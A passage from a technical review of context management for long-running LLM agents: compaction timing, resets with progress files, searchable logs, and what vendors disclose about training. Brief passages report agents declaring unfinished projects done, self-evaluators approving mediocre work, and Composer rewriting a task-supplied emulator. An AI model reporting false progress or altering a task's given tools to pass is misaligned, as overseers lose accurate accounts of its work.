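The experiment also changed more than the timing of compaction. The model-driven agent chose what to remove, could recover it from the archive and could see how much space it had left. The harness always kept the last ten events, which may have included long documents the agent no longer needed. GPT-6.1 Sol's baseline score was also unusually low, about half of Kimi K3's with the same harness and budget. The jump from 21% to 56% is too large to be sampling error, but it may be due as much to that low baseline as to the benefit of choosing when to compact.

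### Training the timing

#### AutoCompact: correcting decisions as they happen

*AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent to decide when to compact. The base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the compaction tool early, even when the prompt explained when to do so. Reinforcement learning can't reward behaviour that hardly ever occurs, so the researchers first had to produce examples of it.

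As the model worked on coding tasks, GPT-5.5-Codex reviewed each proposed action and replaced bad ones before they took effect. For example, if the model had located the bug but was about to search again, GPT-5.5-Codex might replace the search with a compaction. It also repaired summaries that omitted something important and redirected the model when it repeated work the summary already covered. Fine-tuning on 1,052 of these corrected runs taught the model the basic habit of compacting. GRPO then trained its compaction decisions, summaries and coding, using whether the final patch passed its tests as the reward.

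| Method | What sets the timing | Context | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | – | 256k | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Fixed trigger, untrained | Length | 16k trigger | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL | Length | 16k trigger | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| SelfCompact | Model, with a list of conditions | 256k | 31.7% | 20.6% |
| AutoCompact, fine-tuning only | Trained model | 256k | 32.2% | 21.7% |
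| AutoCompact, with GRPO | Trained model | 256k | 39.6% | 24.5% |

AutoCompact scored 6.9 points higher than CompactionRL on SWE-bench Verified, but the difference can't be attributed to timing alone, because CompactionRL had to compact at 16,000 tokens and AutoCompact had a 256,000-token window. Most of AutoCompact's gain came from GRPO. No agent in the table received the same GRPO training with its full history, so an unknown part of that gain may come from better coding. Fine-tuning alone added only 1.8 points over keeping the full history, or nine problems out of 500.

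Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of compaction by ignoring the trained model's requests to compact. Its pass rate fell, so compaction did help that model. But the model had learned to work from short summaries, and without compaction it had to work from long histories, which it had less training in using.

#### Two methods named MEMENTO

*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B to answer questions about whole books with a context window of at most 20,000 tokens. The agent can write a note at any time. When its window fills or it requests a restart, it continues in a new window that contains only the task, the tool instructions and its saved notes.

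Here too, models rarely used the tool properly without training. GPT-5.5 wrote no notes on 337 test questions, and none of 12,000 trial runs by GLM-5.3 contained a valid note. The researchers therefore had GLM-5.3 insert notes into its own successful runs afterwards, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 of the results. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and giving a bonus for valid notes. To count as valid, notes had to cover new work, differ from one another and be in place before each restart, and the whole run had to contain fewer than five.

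Both stages were necessary. With reinforcement learning alone, the model almost stopped compacting within 20 training steps, and it finished with 57.5% accuracy. With fine-tuning alone, it compacted too often and scored 42.4%. With both, it scored 66.3%. All three scores come from the same set-up, which keeps the notes and any steps after the latest note. (Zhang and colleagues call this "context folding", but it has no branches.)

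Even the fully trained model restarted only about 0.15 times per training run on average, so most questions fitted in one window. Still, letting a version of the trained model continue past a single window raised its score from 58.6% to 66.9%. The paper's comparison with GPT-5.5 is much less informative because GPT-5.5 answered in the required format in only 21.4% of its runs. It scored 13.1% in the same harness, and 57.1% after correcting for format.

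An earlier method of the same name, from Microsoft, applies the idea to reasoning without tools. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, train models to divide their reasoning into blocks and summarise each one, after which the block itself drops out of view. To make training examples, they had a language model score every gap between sentences from 0 (in the middle of a thought) to 3 (a major change of direction). An algorithm then chose the cuts that maximised

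(1/K) Σ s − 0.5 σ/μ

where K is the number of blocks, s is the score at each cut, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the block lengths. The second term discourages very uneven blocks. Asking a strong model to divide the whole text directly had failed, because it had to weigh too many possible divisions at once.

Fine-tuning on these examples reduced Qwen3-8B's peak memory use for stored context by about 60% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. But accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for a model trained on the same reasoning without blocks. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 64.9%, but it rewarded only correct answers, and the model drifted towards fewer, longer blocks. Kontonis and colleagues had to end any block that reached 7,000 tokens.

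#### Rewarding cheaper successes

In both MEMENTO projects, a reward for correct answers gave the model little reason to compact unless it was running out of room. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, address this by rewarding efficiency. Their models see their own context as a file and can edit it however they like with ordinary shell commands. A direct reward for edits could encourage pointless ones, so training compares the compute cost of successful attempts at the same task:

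A_eff = clip( (c̄ − cᵢ) / c̄, −1, 1 )

Here cᵢ is the cost of attempt i and c̄ is the average cost of the successful attempts. If three successes cost 8, 10 and 12 units, they receive 0.2, 0 and −0.2. Training multiplies these values by a chosen weight and adds them to the usual advantage. Failed attempts receive no such adjustment, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

Qwen3.5-9B, trained to edit its own context, improved from 28.8% to 42.5% on BrowseComp-Plus. It scored only 0.4 points higher than an agent that used ordinary summaries and was trained with the same recipe, but it used 38.8% less compute. Because both agents were trained, this comparison is more useful than the before-and-after scores, and it is some of the best evidence on what control over the context adds. On this task, that control mainly reduced compute rather than improving accuracy.

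Untrained models with the same freedom did comparatively better. With a 32,000-token limit, Qwen3.6-27B scored 11.4% higher on BrowseComp-Plus than the strongest of several existing methods. None of the existing methods, including context folding and SelfCompact, was perfect on simple memory tests, such as keeping a Sudoku board up to date as a user enters moves. Most had to rewrite the whole board to change one number.

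### Making edits cheaper

Shao and colleagues reduce the reprocessing that follows an edit in the middle of the history by keeping the cached results for later text whose wording hasn't changed. This cut server compute by 35% at about the same performance. Devoto and colleagues built a similar prototype for Qwen3.6-27B that reduced prompt processing per request by 4–15%, with no measurable change in accuracy.

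This is an approximation, because the cached results still reflect the text that the model removed, but that can be useful. Kontonis and colleagues keep the cached results for each summary, which the model computed while it could still read the original block. When they recomputed these results from the summaries alone, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The original cache evidently holds information that the words of the summary don't, but nobody can read that information, and it disappears if the cache is lost.

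### Compacting too late or too often

A fixed trigger can interrupt a subtask, but it guarantees that compaction happens. A model that controls the timing may never compact. Opus 5.5 almost never did under NVIDIA's standard instructions. A model may also compact far too soon. When Devoto and colleagues removed the advice to wait until 85% of the budget was used, Kimi K3's median first compaction moved from 84% to 29% of a 128,000-token budget, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's moved from 83% to 40% of a 256,000-token budget. Opus started compacting regularly, at a median of 16% of the 128,000-token budget.

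Devoto and colleagues use the term "context anxiety" for this habit of compacting while there is still plenty of room. The habit hurt Kimi and DeepSeek. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, they scored about 8 points below ordinary compaction without the advice, though that is a difference of only about seven of the 90 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus showed no comparable loss. One possible cause is training that punishes long rollouts. Kimi K3's developers gave a reward of −1 to attempts that exceeded a token budget, which could teach a model to save tokens even when it doesn't need to.

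Compacting too late is also easier for a harness to correct than compacting too early. If the model waits too long, a fixed trigger can take over, and AutoCompact has one as a fallback when its window is small. If the model compacts too early, the harness can't restore what the summary left out unless it has kept the original text, as NOOA does. Even then, the model has to detect that something is missing. This favours giving the model some choice over when to compact, along with a late fixed trigger and an archive of the original text, although none of these experiments tests that combination against its separate parts.

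A harness might instead predict when compaction would do harm. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) looks for warning signs in what the agent did just before each compaction, using paired replays to compare outcomes. The paper reports only a "modest, bounded effect", so an agent's recent actions seem to be a weak guide to when to delay compaction.

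## Fresh contexts with notes, progress files and searchable logs

Compaction and folding let an agent continue from a shortened history. A context reset drops the entire history. The next window starts from the standing instructions and a handoff, such as a page of notes or a list of files to read. In a coding task, the half-finished program on disk is also part of the handoff.

Resets and compaction are similar. SUPO's rebuilt context contains only the original prompt and a summary, and RECAP prompts the model to write its summary as a handoff to another agent. The main practical difference is that an agent writes a compaction summary all at once, whereas notes in a file can build up over a whole session and stay word for word until somebody edits them. A fact from the first window can reach the tenth without being rewritten nine times, as long as the agent wrote it down and opens the file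 in a later window.

### Anthropic's coding harness, file by file

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for building software over many context windows. It compares the problem to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. In the harness, an initializer agent runs once to set up the project. A coding agent then makes a little progress in each session and leaves files for the next. JR Academy, which teaches a course on such harnesses, notes that the two agents have different prompts but can use the same model.

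RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says It Solved The Long-running AI Agent Problem* reports two failures that Anthropic saw when it gave Opus 4.5 a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". In the first, the agent attempted too much at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. In the second, later in a project, an agent saw that a lot already worked and declared the job finished.

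The table lists what the agents leave on disk. The file names come from Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the post, and how the table matches files to failures largely follows JR Academy.

| What is on disk | Contents | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Setup script (`init.sh`) | Commands that start the development environment | A session wastes its first steps working out how to run the app |
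| Feature list (JSON) | More than 200 things the finished product must do | An agent tries to build everything at once, or stops too early |
| Progress notes (`claude-progress.txt`) | What earlier sessions did | A session rereads the code and guesses how far the work has got |
| Git history | Every saved version of the code | A change breaks something that worked, with no way back |

The feature list addresses both failures Anthropic described. Each session takes one feature from the list, which makes running out of context halfway less likely, and the project isn't finished while entries remain open. JR Academy recommends making the list immutable, which prevents an agent from finishing the project by deleting entries. It also recommends that the list test whole user actions, because unit tests can pass while what the user wants to do still fails.

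The progress notes and the git history overlap. Git shows exactly what changed, and the notes can add what the agent was trying to do and what it left unfinished. Git also lets a session return to the last working version, which Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness* describes as the agent's undo mechanism.

Suppose an agent building a chat app begins its fourteenth session. It reads the notes and learns that session 13 added file uploads. It runs the setup script, tests the app's basic functions and finds that logging in no longer works. It fixes that first, because adding new code on top of a broken login would make the fault harder to find. Then it builds and tests the next feature on the list, which lets users rename a conversation. Finally, it commits the code and updates the notes. If the context window ended at that point, very little would be lost going into session 15.

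Practitioners have mostly praised the design for this structure. Artem Bredikhin, quoted by InfoQ (2026), credits the feature specifications, enforced testing, small commits and setup script. But Anthropic's post explains the reason for each file and reports no tests of the harness without it. Anthropic also calls the design "one possible set of solutions", and demonstrated it only on web apps.

### Why Sonnet 4.5 needed resets and Opus 4.5 didn't

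The files would also be useful alongside compaction, but Anthropic emptied the window as well because of how one model behaved. *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that some models start wrapping up their work as they approach what they take to be their context limit, which Anthropic calls context anxiety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction alone wasn't enough for good performance on long tasks.

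According to the post, compaction lets the same agent keep going on a shortened history, so the anxiety can persist, while a reset starts a new agent without that history. The post doesn't explain why a model would still rush to finish after compaction has freed most of its window. Perhaps a summary of hours of work suggests that the job is nearly over, but a handoff file could suggest the same. Resets also require a handoff that contains everything the next agent needs, and each one adds tokens, delay and machinery to maintain.

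Anthropic's two posts differ slightly on whether Opus 4.5 still showed the behaviour. *Harness design* says Opus 4.5 "largely removed" it, so its author dropped resets and ran each agent as one continuous session with automatic compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behaviour was gone when the company ran the same harness on Opus 4.5, and that the resets had become "dead weight". Neither post gives scores with and without resets, so the size of the change is unknown.

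The Opus 4.5 harness in *Harness design* dropped context resets because the quirk they corrected had disappeared with that model. Its agents still communicated by writing files for one another, and a planner expanded a short request into a full specification. When Opus 4.6 came out, the author also removed the division of the work into sprints but kept the planner, because without it the agent started building before it had specified the work and produced an app with fewer features.

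All of these posts report what happened when Anthropic changed the harness, the software around a finished model. They don't say whether Claude's training included resets or progress files, or why Opus 4.5 lost the habit.

Devoto and colleagues also use the term "context anxiety" for premature compaction, which is almost the reverse of Sonnet 4.5's problem. In their experiment, Opus 5.5 tended to answer and stop when warned about its budget, which is closer to Sonnet 4.5's problem. The old habit may have returned in a newer model, or Opus 5.5 may just have responded reasonably to an explicit warning.

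### What models write when they choose for themselves

Anthropic's coding harness prescribes the files. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) looks at what models record when they decide for themselves. The models played the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player earns badges by defeating gym leaders, and each had a folder in which it could write and reread anything it liked. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) gives these figures:

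| After about 10,000 steps | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413, in 225 folders | 10 |
| Characters of notes | Nearly 1,000,000 | About 43,000 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, item or character. These notes soon went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it spent 17 steps only creating and deleting files. Fable 5 recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, which would otherwise have been lost. It left out anything the screen would show, such as its money or its position on the map.

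This is a good illustration but weak evidence, because Anthropic compared only one run per model, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. The newer model would also probably have won more badges with any notes, since Sonnet 3.7 came out in early 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Swapping the two models' note folders would separate the quality of the notes from each model's skill at the game. The blogger qingze describes an earlier Anthropic post that shows the same pattern with the same confound. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was stuck in the second town after 14,000 steps, while Opus 4.6 had 10 files and three badges.

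Qubit reports that more advanced Claude models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them decide what to write. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, telling the models to record only failures reduced the benefit of having a memory. A fixed scheme for notes can become outdated, as the resets did, once a model chooses what to record better than the scheme's designer.

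None of this involved training. The memory is saved text that the model can read again, and the model's weights stay the same.

### Keeping the whole log

The writer of a note has to predict what a later window will need. An alternative is to keep the full history outside the window and let the agent look up what it needs. Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores every event of a session in an append-only log. The harness can fetch any range of events by position, such as the few before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new one can resume from the last event.

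Fetching by position works when the agent knows roughly where to look. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) introduces GrepMem, which searches the log by its text instead. It is named after grep, a standard command for finding lines that match a pattern. GrepMem also involves training, as did the Zhang team's MEMENTO, which restarts from saved notes. If those notes leave something out, a MEMENTO agent has no other record to consult.

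GrepMem adds a log to SUPO's loop of summaries. As the agent works, the harness copies every message, tool call and tool output into a plain-text file. After the first compaction, the agent gets a tool, `grep_history`, that searches this file. It returns matching lines in the order they occurred, ten at a time by default. Each match comes with a line of surrounding text and a label giving the turn and tool call it came from. The tool can also return only the number of matches.

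Suppose an agent reads in its first window that a letter dates from 1871. The summary mentions the letter but not the year, and two windows later the agent needs the year. With only the summary, it would have to find the document again. With GrepMem, it can search its log for the recipient's name and read the original line.

The training algorithm treats a search of the log like any other action. Yang and colleagues use GRPO with one reward for the whole rollout and don't score the summaries or search patterns separately. They trained Qwen3.5-9B five times on the same 4,000 tasks with a 32,768-token window, once for each way of managing context: ReAct (full history), masking, SUPO, GrepMem, and a version of MemGPT, an older design in which the agent maintains a notepad, an archive and a searchable message history.

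The evaluation covered three benchmarks. In BCP-Multi, the agent researches three BrowseComp-Plus questions in one session. In AMA-Bench, the agent answers questions about recordings of other agents' work, which it either searches as a file or receives piece by piece before seeing the questions. In ContextBench, from Shao and colleagues' *Context Language Models*, the agent receives a long stream of records, either key-value pairs or service logs, and then answers 24 questions about them. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

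| Method | BCP-Multi | AMA-Bench, file | AMA-Bench, stream | ContextBench, keys and values | ContextBench, service logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.0 → 0.2 | 22.4 → 38.3 | 26.2 → 26.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Masking | 18.6 → 34.8 | 42.3 → 44.5 | 42.1 → 44.9 | 13.3 → 20.7 | 5.5 → 6.6 |
| SUPO | 45.2 → 38.1 | 45.5 → 45.5 | 41.7 → 45.2 | 10.9 → 13.9 | 6.6 → 6.6 |
| MemGPT-style | 34.4 → 39.9 | 45.4 → 46.4 | 46.1 → 45.4 | 95.8 → 99.9 | 48.9 → 50.0 |
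| GrepMem | 40.9 → 46.9 | 46.9 → 46.3 | 45.8 → 46.1 | 93.9 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 95.3 |

On BCP-Multi, the trained GrepMem agent beat the trained SUPO agent by 8.8 points while using only 6% more tokens. Sessions averaged 25 to 27 compactions for these two methods, which is long enough to test memory properly. But most of GrepMem's lead comes from SUPO getting worse. SUPO was ahead by 4.3 points before training, which then lowered its score by 7.1. Trained GrepMem beats untrained SUPO by 1.7 points, which is about the sampling error of either score.

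It's unclear why training hurt SUPO here, when it had raised accuracy on every benchmark in Lu and colleagues' own experiments. The training tasks may have been a poor fit for SUPO, since 70% of them had only one question. The drop could also come from an unlucky training run, since each method seems to have been trained only once, and Yang and colleagues' confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. GrepMem did gain 6.0 points from the same recipe, which supports the idea that training can teach an agent to use its log. It's still an open question how far the log beats a well-trained summary on research questions.

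### Does ContextBench favour exact recall?

GrepMem's largest lead is on ContextBench, where it scored 95–97% and the methods that discard text scored at most 21%. This benchmark is close to ideal for a searchable log because the agent sees the questions only after the stream has ended, and they ask for an exact value, a particular log entry or the number of entries that meet some condition.

The streams run from 33,000 to 968,000 tokens. A window of 32,768 tokens can hold at most 3.4% of the longest one, so even a perfect summariser would have to drop nearly all of its records without knowing which ones the questions will need. The 21% therefore mostly reflects what fits in the window and is weak evidence of how well these agents summarise. Looking up a record in the log is easy because the question contains a key that also appears in the log.

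The MemGPT-style agent, which can also search its past messages, did slightly better than GrepMem on keys and values (99.9% against 97.4%). It fell far behind only on the service logs (50.0% against 95.3%). Those questions involve counting, and GrepMem's tool can count matches, so the gap may be due more to that feature than to keeping a plain-text log. GrepMem used less than a third as many tokens as the MemGPT-style agent on ContextBench.

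Synthetic streams in the style of ContextBench made up 15% of the training tasks, so all five methods had the same practice for this test. This doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it makes the scores a less reliable guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks. GrepMem scored 93.9% on keys and values before any training, so the tool accounts for most of that result. Reinforcement learning helped mainly on the service logs, where it added 20.3 points.

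AMA-Bench questions depend less on exact wording. Many concern causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. In the streamed version, all methods except ReAct scored within 1.2 points of one another, even though the agent again saw the questions only after the recording. GrepMem searched its log about 19 times per recording and used 2.3 times as many tokens as SUPO, and it scored 0.9 points higher. When every agent could search the original recording as a file, a log of the agent's own history made almost no difference.

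Yang and colleagues didn't test coding, and these results suggest reasons both for and against using a log there. Coding agents need exact strings, such as file paths and error messages. But most of the material is still on disk, as in the file version of AMA-Bench, and an agent can reopen a source file at any time. The log would be most useful for things that exist nowhere else, such as the output of a test run before the last edit.

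Searching by text also requires guessing the right words. If the log contains "connection refused" and the agent searches for "network error", it finds nothing and may conclude that there was nothing to find. In *Memex(RL)* (2026), the agent labels its memories instead. It moves the original text into an external store and keeps a short summary and an index of the stored items in its context. It can then fetch an item by its label, and reinforcement learning trains both the storing and the fetching. Because the index lists what is stored, the agent doesn't have to guess at wording. A badly chosen label can still hide an item, and the agent has to choose the label before it knows what it will need. The Yang study doesn't include a direct comparison with this method.

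### When notes are wrong or out of date

If a note is missing, the agent has to spend some time finding the information again. A wrong note can be worse, because the agent starts a new window with no memory of how the note came about and no particular reason to doubt it.

In Anthropic's Pokémon study, Claude had to cross a cave system, Mt. Moon, from west to east to reach the next city. Its notes wrongly placed a building by the western entrance on the eastern side, so each time Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain. According to Qubit, Claude fell off the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town, and never reached the city beyond the cave.

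The researchers then had the model check the same notes against the word-for-word log of the session. The model found and corrected the mistake, and a new run reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. The correction was possible only because the log had survived, since the model had nothing else to check the notes against. Anthropic calls this kind of review between sessions "dreaming" and offers it to developers as a scheduled process (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

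Some errors in an agent's notes begin as guesses. 杨 reports that in a test of learning from database questions, Sonnet 4.6 filled its memory with rules it hadn't verified, while Opus 5 stored rules it had checked. Other errors come from agents judging their own work. The *Harness design* post found that agents confidently praise what they have made even when it is mediocre, so a progress file that calls a feature finished may record only the agent's opinion. The post therefore used a separate evaluator, which clicked through the running app like a user. The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning because it at first identified real problems and then talked itself into approving the work anyway.

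Correct notes can also go out of date. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent whose memory only grew scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. GrepMem's log also only grows, and its search lists the oldest matches first. An agent looking up a test result in a long coding session might read a failure it fixed hours ago, unless it pages through to the latest match. It can tell that the result is old from the turn labels, but only if it checks them.

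Reviewing notes takes compute, so an agent can't recheck everything. Anthropic's researchers suggest checking notes more often if they go out of date easily or the model uses them a lot. Notes that the harness loads at the start of every task need particular care, since an error in them affects all later work. Thomas suggests dating entries, separating confirmed decisions from guesses and keeping the document that justifies each rule.

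The largest test of such upkeep used about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents built on Opus 5 wrote and revised a wiki about them. When the model answered 25 questions using only the wiki, the share of grading criteria it met rose from 13% to 48%. Searching the original documents did slightly better, at 53%, and adding the wiki to that search raised the score to 61% and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. On company merger documents, Portfolio reports 87% with a wiki and 73% with direct search for questions that drew on several sources. But *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) notes that the wiki had no clear benefit on a task where finding one document was usually enough.

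## What is public about Codex, Composer, GLM and Claude

Researchers who publish a training method usually report their triggers, limits and rewards. Companies that sell coding agents reveal much less, and much of what they reveal is about the harness. A harness can compact the context of any model, including one that never saw a summary in training, so automatic compaction in a product isn't evidence that its model learned to work with compacted context. Compaction can even make a model perform worse, as it did for GLM-4.7-Flash after ordinary reinforcement learning.

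Cursor has described its training for compaction in the most detail. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains for compaction but hasn't explained how. The evidence for GLM-5.2 comes mainly from a paper's abstract. Anthropic has described a different kind of training, in which the model learns how much of its context window it has used.

### Composer: one reward for the work and the summaries

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and Composer is the model it trains for that agent. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe a procedure called self-summarisation. It is compaction in which the model being trained writes the summaries, and it has four steps:

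1. Composer works from a prompt until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens.
2. The harness inserts a request to summarise the context.
3. Composer uses a scratch space to think about what to keep, then writes a condensed version.
4. Composer returns to the first step with this summary and some "conversation state", such as its plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

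If the harness stores the plan and task list separately, as the fourth step suggests, they won't be lost when a summary is poor. CompactionRL has the model write pending tasks into the summary instead. CompactionRL and RECAP also copy recent steps word for word. Cassano and Rush don't mention doing this, but their list of what the state includes is open-ended.

A training rollout can contain several of these loops. Every token that Composer writes in the chain, including its summaries, receives the final reward, as in SUPO. Cassano and Rush report that this required no significant changes to their training.

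The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training in more detail. Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor first continued training this model on code, mostly in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then briefly in sequences of 256,000. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning in the same harness that Cursor's users run. This stage compares several rollouts of each task, as GRPO does, and never uses a task twice.

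Composer 2's reward covers whether the code works, how concise it is, and how well it follows good engineering practice. Additional rewards cover coding style and communication, and a penalty applies when the model creates a to-do list and leaves items unfinished.

These extra terms help explain why Cursor, unlike standard GRPO, doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in a group. Suppose all eight rollouts solve a task, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.98 because their style is slightly worse. The average is 0.99, so the advantages are +0.01 and −0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.01, would turn them into +1 and −1, and a trivial difference in style would count about as much as the difference between success and failure.

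Composer 2 also pays a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines several measures of effort, including thinking tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises with effort, but more and more slowly. For example, with k = 1 and q = 0.5, one more unit of effort adds about 1 to the penalty at the start of a rollout and about 0.1 after 99 units. This encourages quick answers to easy requests while adding little penalty for each extra step in a long task. A penalty that rose at a constant rate would much more strongly discourage rollouts that need several windows.

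SUPO doesn't train on rollouts that run out of room, and it did worse on BrowseComp-Plus without this rule. Cursor does train on them, because it saw no benefit from excluding them in small-scale tests. One possible reason for the difference is that SUPO allowed only two summaries per rollout in the BrowseComp-Plus experiments. Cursor reports that self-summarisation makes such rollouts less common, but its account doesn't give a maximum number of summaries.

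### The evidence for Composer's summaries

Cassano and Rush compared self-summarisation with a carefully tuned summary prompt on hard software engineering tasks. They tested compaction thresholds of 80,000 and 40,000 tokens; the lower threshold makes the model summarise more often.

| | Prompted baseline | Composer's self-summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Thousands of tokens, with nearly a dozen sections on what to keep | Little more than "Please summarize the conversation" |
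| Average length of the condensed context | Over 5,000 tokens | About 1,000 tokens |

The shorter version leaves about 4,000 more tokens for work in each later window, which is a tenth of the window at the 40,000-token trigger. Cassano and Rush also report that self-summarisation reuses cached computation and consistently reduces "the error from compaction" by 50%.

The text doesn't define this error, but it is probably the drop in score when a model has to compact. If Composer scored 60% with its full history and 54% with the baseline's summaries, halving the error would raise its score by only three points, to 57%.

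The test also favours Composer for a reason other than better summaries. In training, Composer practised continuing from its own short summaries, so the baseline's long, structured ones were probably less familiar. RECAP's search experiments suggest that this practice matters, because training the actions after a summary helped more than rewarding the summary. A fairer test would include a version of Composer that had practised continuing from the baseline's summaries.

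Training on the final reward doesn't always produce short summaries. When Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with CompactionRL, its summaries became longer and more detailed, but they became shorter when summary tokens were left out of the loss. Composer 2's effort penalty could favour shorter summaries, but Cursor doesn't list summary tokens among the penalty's measures.

The scores come from CursorBench, an internal benchmark that Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. It has advantages for this purpose, because its tasks require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, and models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. But outsiders can't rerun the test or check the grading, and Cursor also built the model and the baseline, so the 50% figure needs independent confirmation. The *Composer 2 Technical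 Report* repeats the claim in its section on self-summarisation without the figure, saying only that the method consistently reduces error.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. These scores reflect its base model and all of its training, so they don't show how much self-summarisation contributed.

#### Porting Doom

Cassano and Rush also describe one long run on a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. The agent receives the source code of the video game Doom and has to compile it for a MIPS processor emulated by a supplied JavaScript program, `vm.js`. The game must then write each frame it draws to an image file. Several strong models had failed this task in the official results. An early research version of Composer solved it in 170 turns, reducing more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000.

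The printed summary comes from the middle of the run, when the game didn't yet work. It lists the files and build settings and notes that the emulator's system call numbers differ from those in real MIPS Linux. It also records that the last run executed 626,581,578 instructions and got stuck in the program's `abort` routine without producing an image. Its list of next steps begins with finding out what called `abort`.

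The summary also notes that Composer had rewritten how `vm.js` handles memory, because the emulator kept running out of memory. Cassano and Rush don't say whether the final solution relied on this change to a program supplied with the task, or how often Composer failed the task. The example therefore shows that a model can complete a hard task despite compaction, but not how reliably.

### GLM-5.2: a claim without settings

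Li and colleagues state in the abstract of the CompactionRL paper that the method is "deployed in the RL pipeline" for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. They were in a position to know because three of the five, including both lead authors, did the work as interns at Z.ai. Their experiments also used slime, an open-source training framework that is the GLM team's own, according to *GLM-5*, Z.ai's code repository for this series of models.

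Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, presents GLM-5.2 as a model with a million-token context window for long-horizon tasks, but doesn't establish how Z.ai trained it. The card links to a launch post and to the technical report on GLM-5. That report covers an earlier model with a 200,000-token window, so it can't confirm how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2.

Secondary sources differ on how much is known about GLM-5.2's training. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the training methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed, though it reports that Z.ai trained the model on long-running jobs such as deep research and complex debugging. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, names "SAO (with compaction)" as a technique behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. This fits Li and colleagues' account, because CompactionRL builds on SAO's single-rollout training. But SemiAnalysis relies heavily on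 Z.ai's announcements, so its list isn't independent confirmation.

The claim is probably true, but it includes little detail about how Z.ai applied the method. Li and colleagues describe settings for two smaller models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. GLM-5.2 has about seven times as many parameters as GLM-4.5-Air and a much longer context window.

With Air's settings, a rollout has a nominal budget of at most 320,000 tokens, about a third of GLM-5.2's window. If Z.ai used similar settings, GLM-5.2 practised compaction on tasks that the finished model could handle without it. That could still make sense because shorter windows require less memory and compute during training. If Z.ai used a much higher limit, it may also have changed the trigger or the maximum number of compactions.

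The claim also doesn't include what share of the training tasks involved compaction or how much it helped. Li and colleagues use the two smaller models in their main comparisons, so a gain of a few points for Air may not carry over to GLM-5.2.

Z.ai has less control over the harness than Cursor. It released GLM-5.2's weights under the MIT licence, so developers can run the model in any harness, with any compaction rule or none. Li and colleagues evaluated their smaller models in Terminus-KIRA, a harness from another company. If a harness uses a different summary request or keeps a different number of recent steps, GLM-5.2 may have to continue from contexts unlike those it was trained on.

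### Codex: from a readable summary to an encrypted item

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for its Codex agent, in November 2025. The launch post, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), describes it as the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". It names compaction as the method and says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) repeats this almost word for word.

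Neither statement describes the reward scheme. OpenAI doesn't say whether the final reward covers the compaction step, as it does in Composer, or how many windows a training rollout could use. "Natively trained" could mean a method like SUPO or CompactionRL, or fine-tuning on examples of compacted work.

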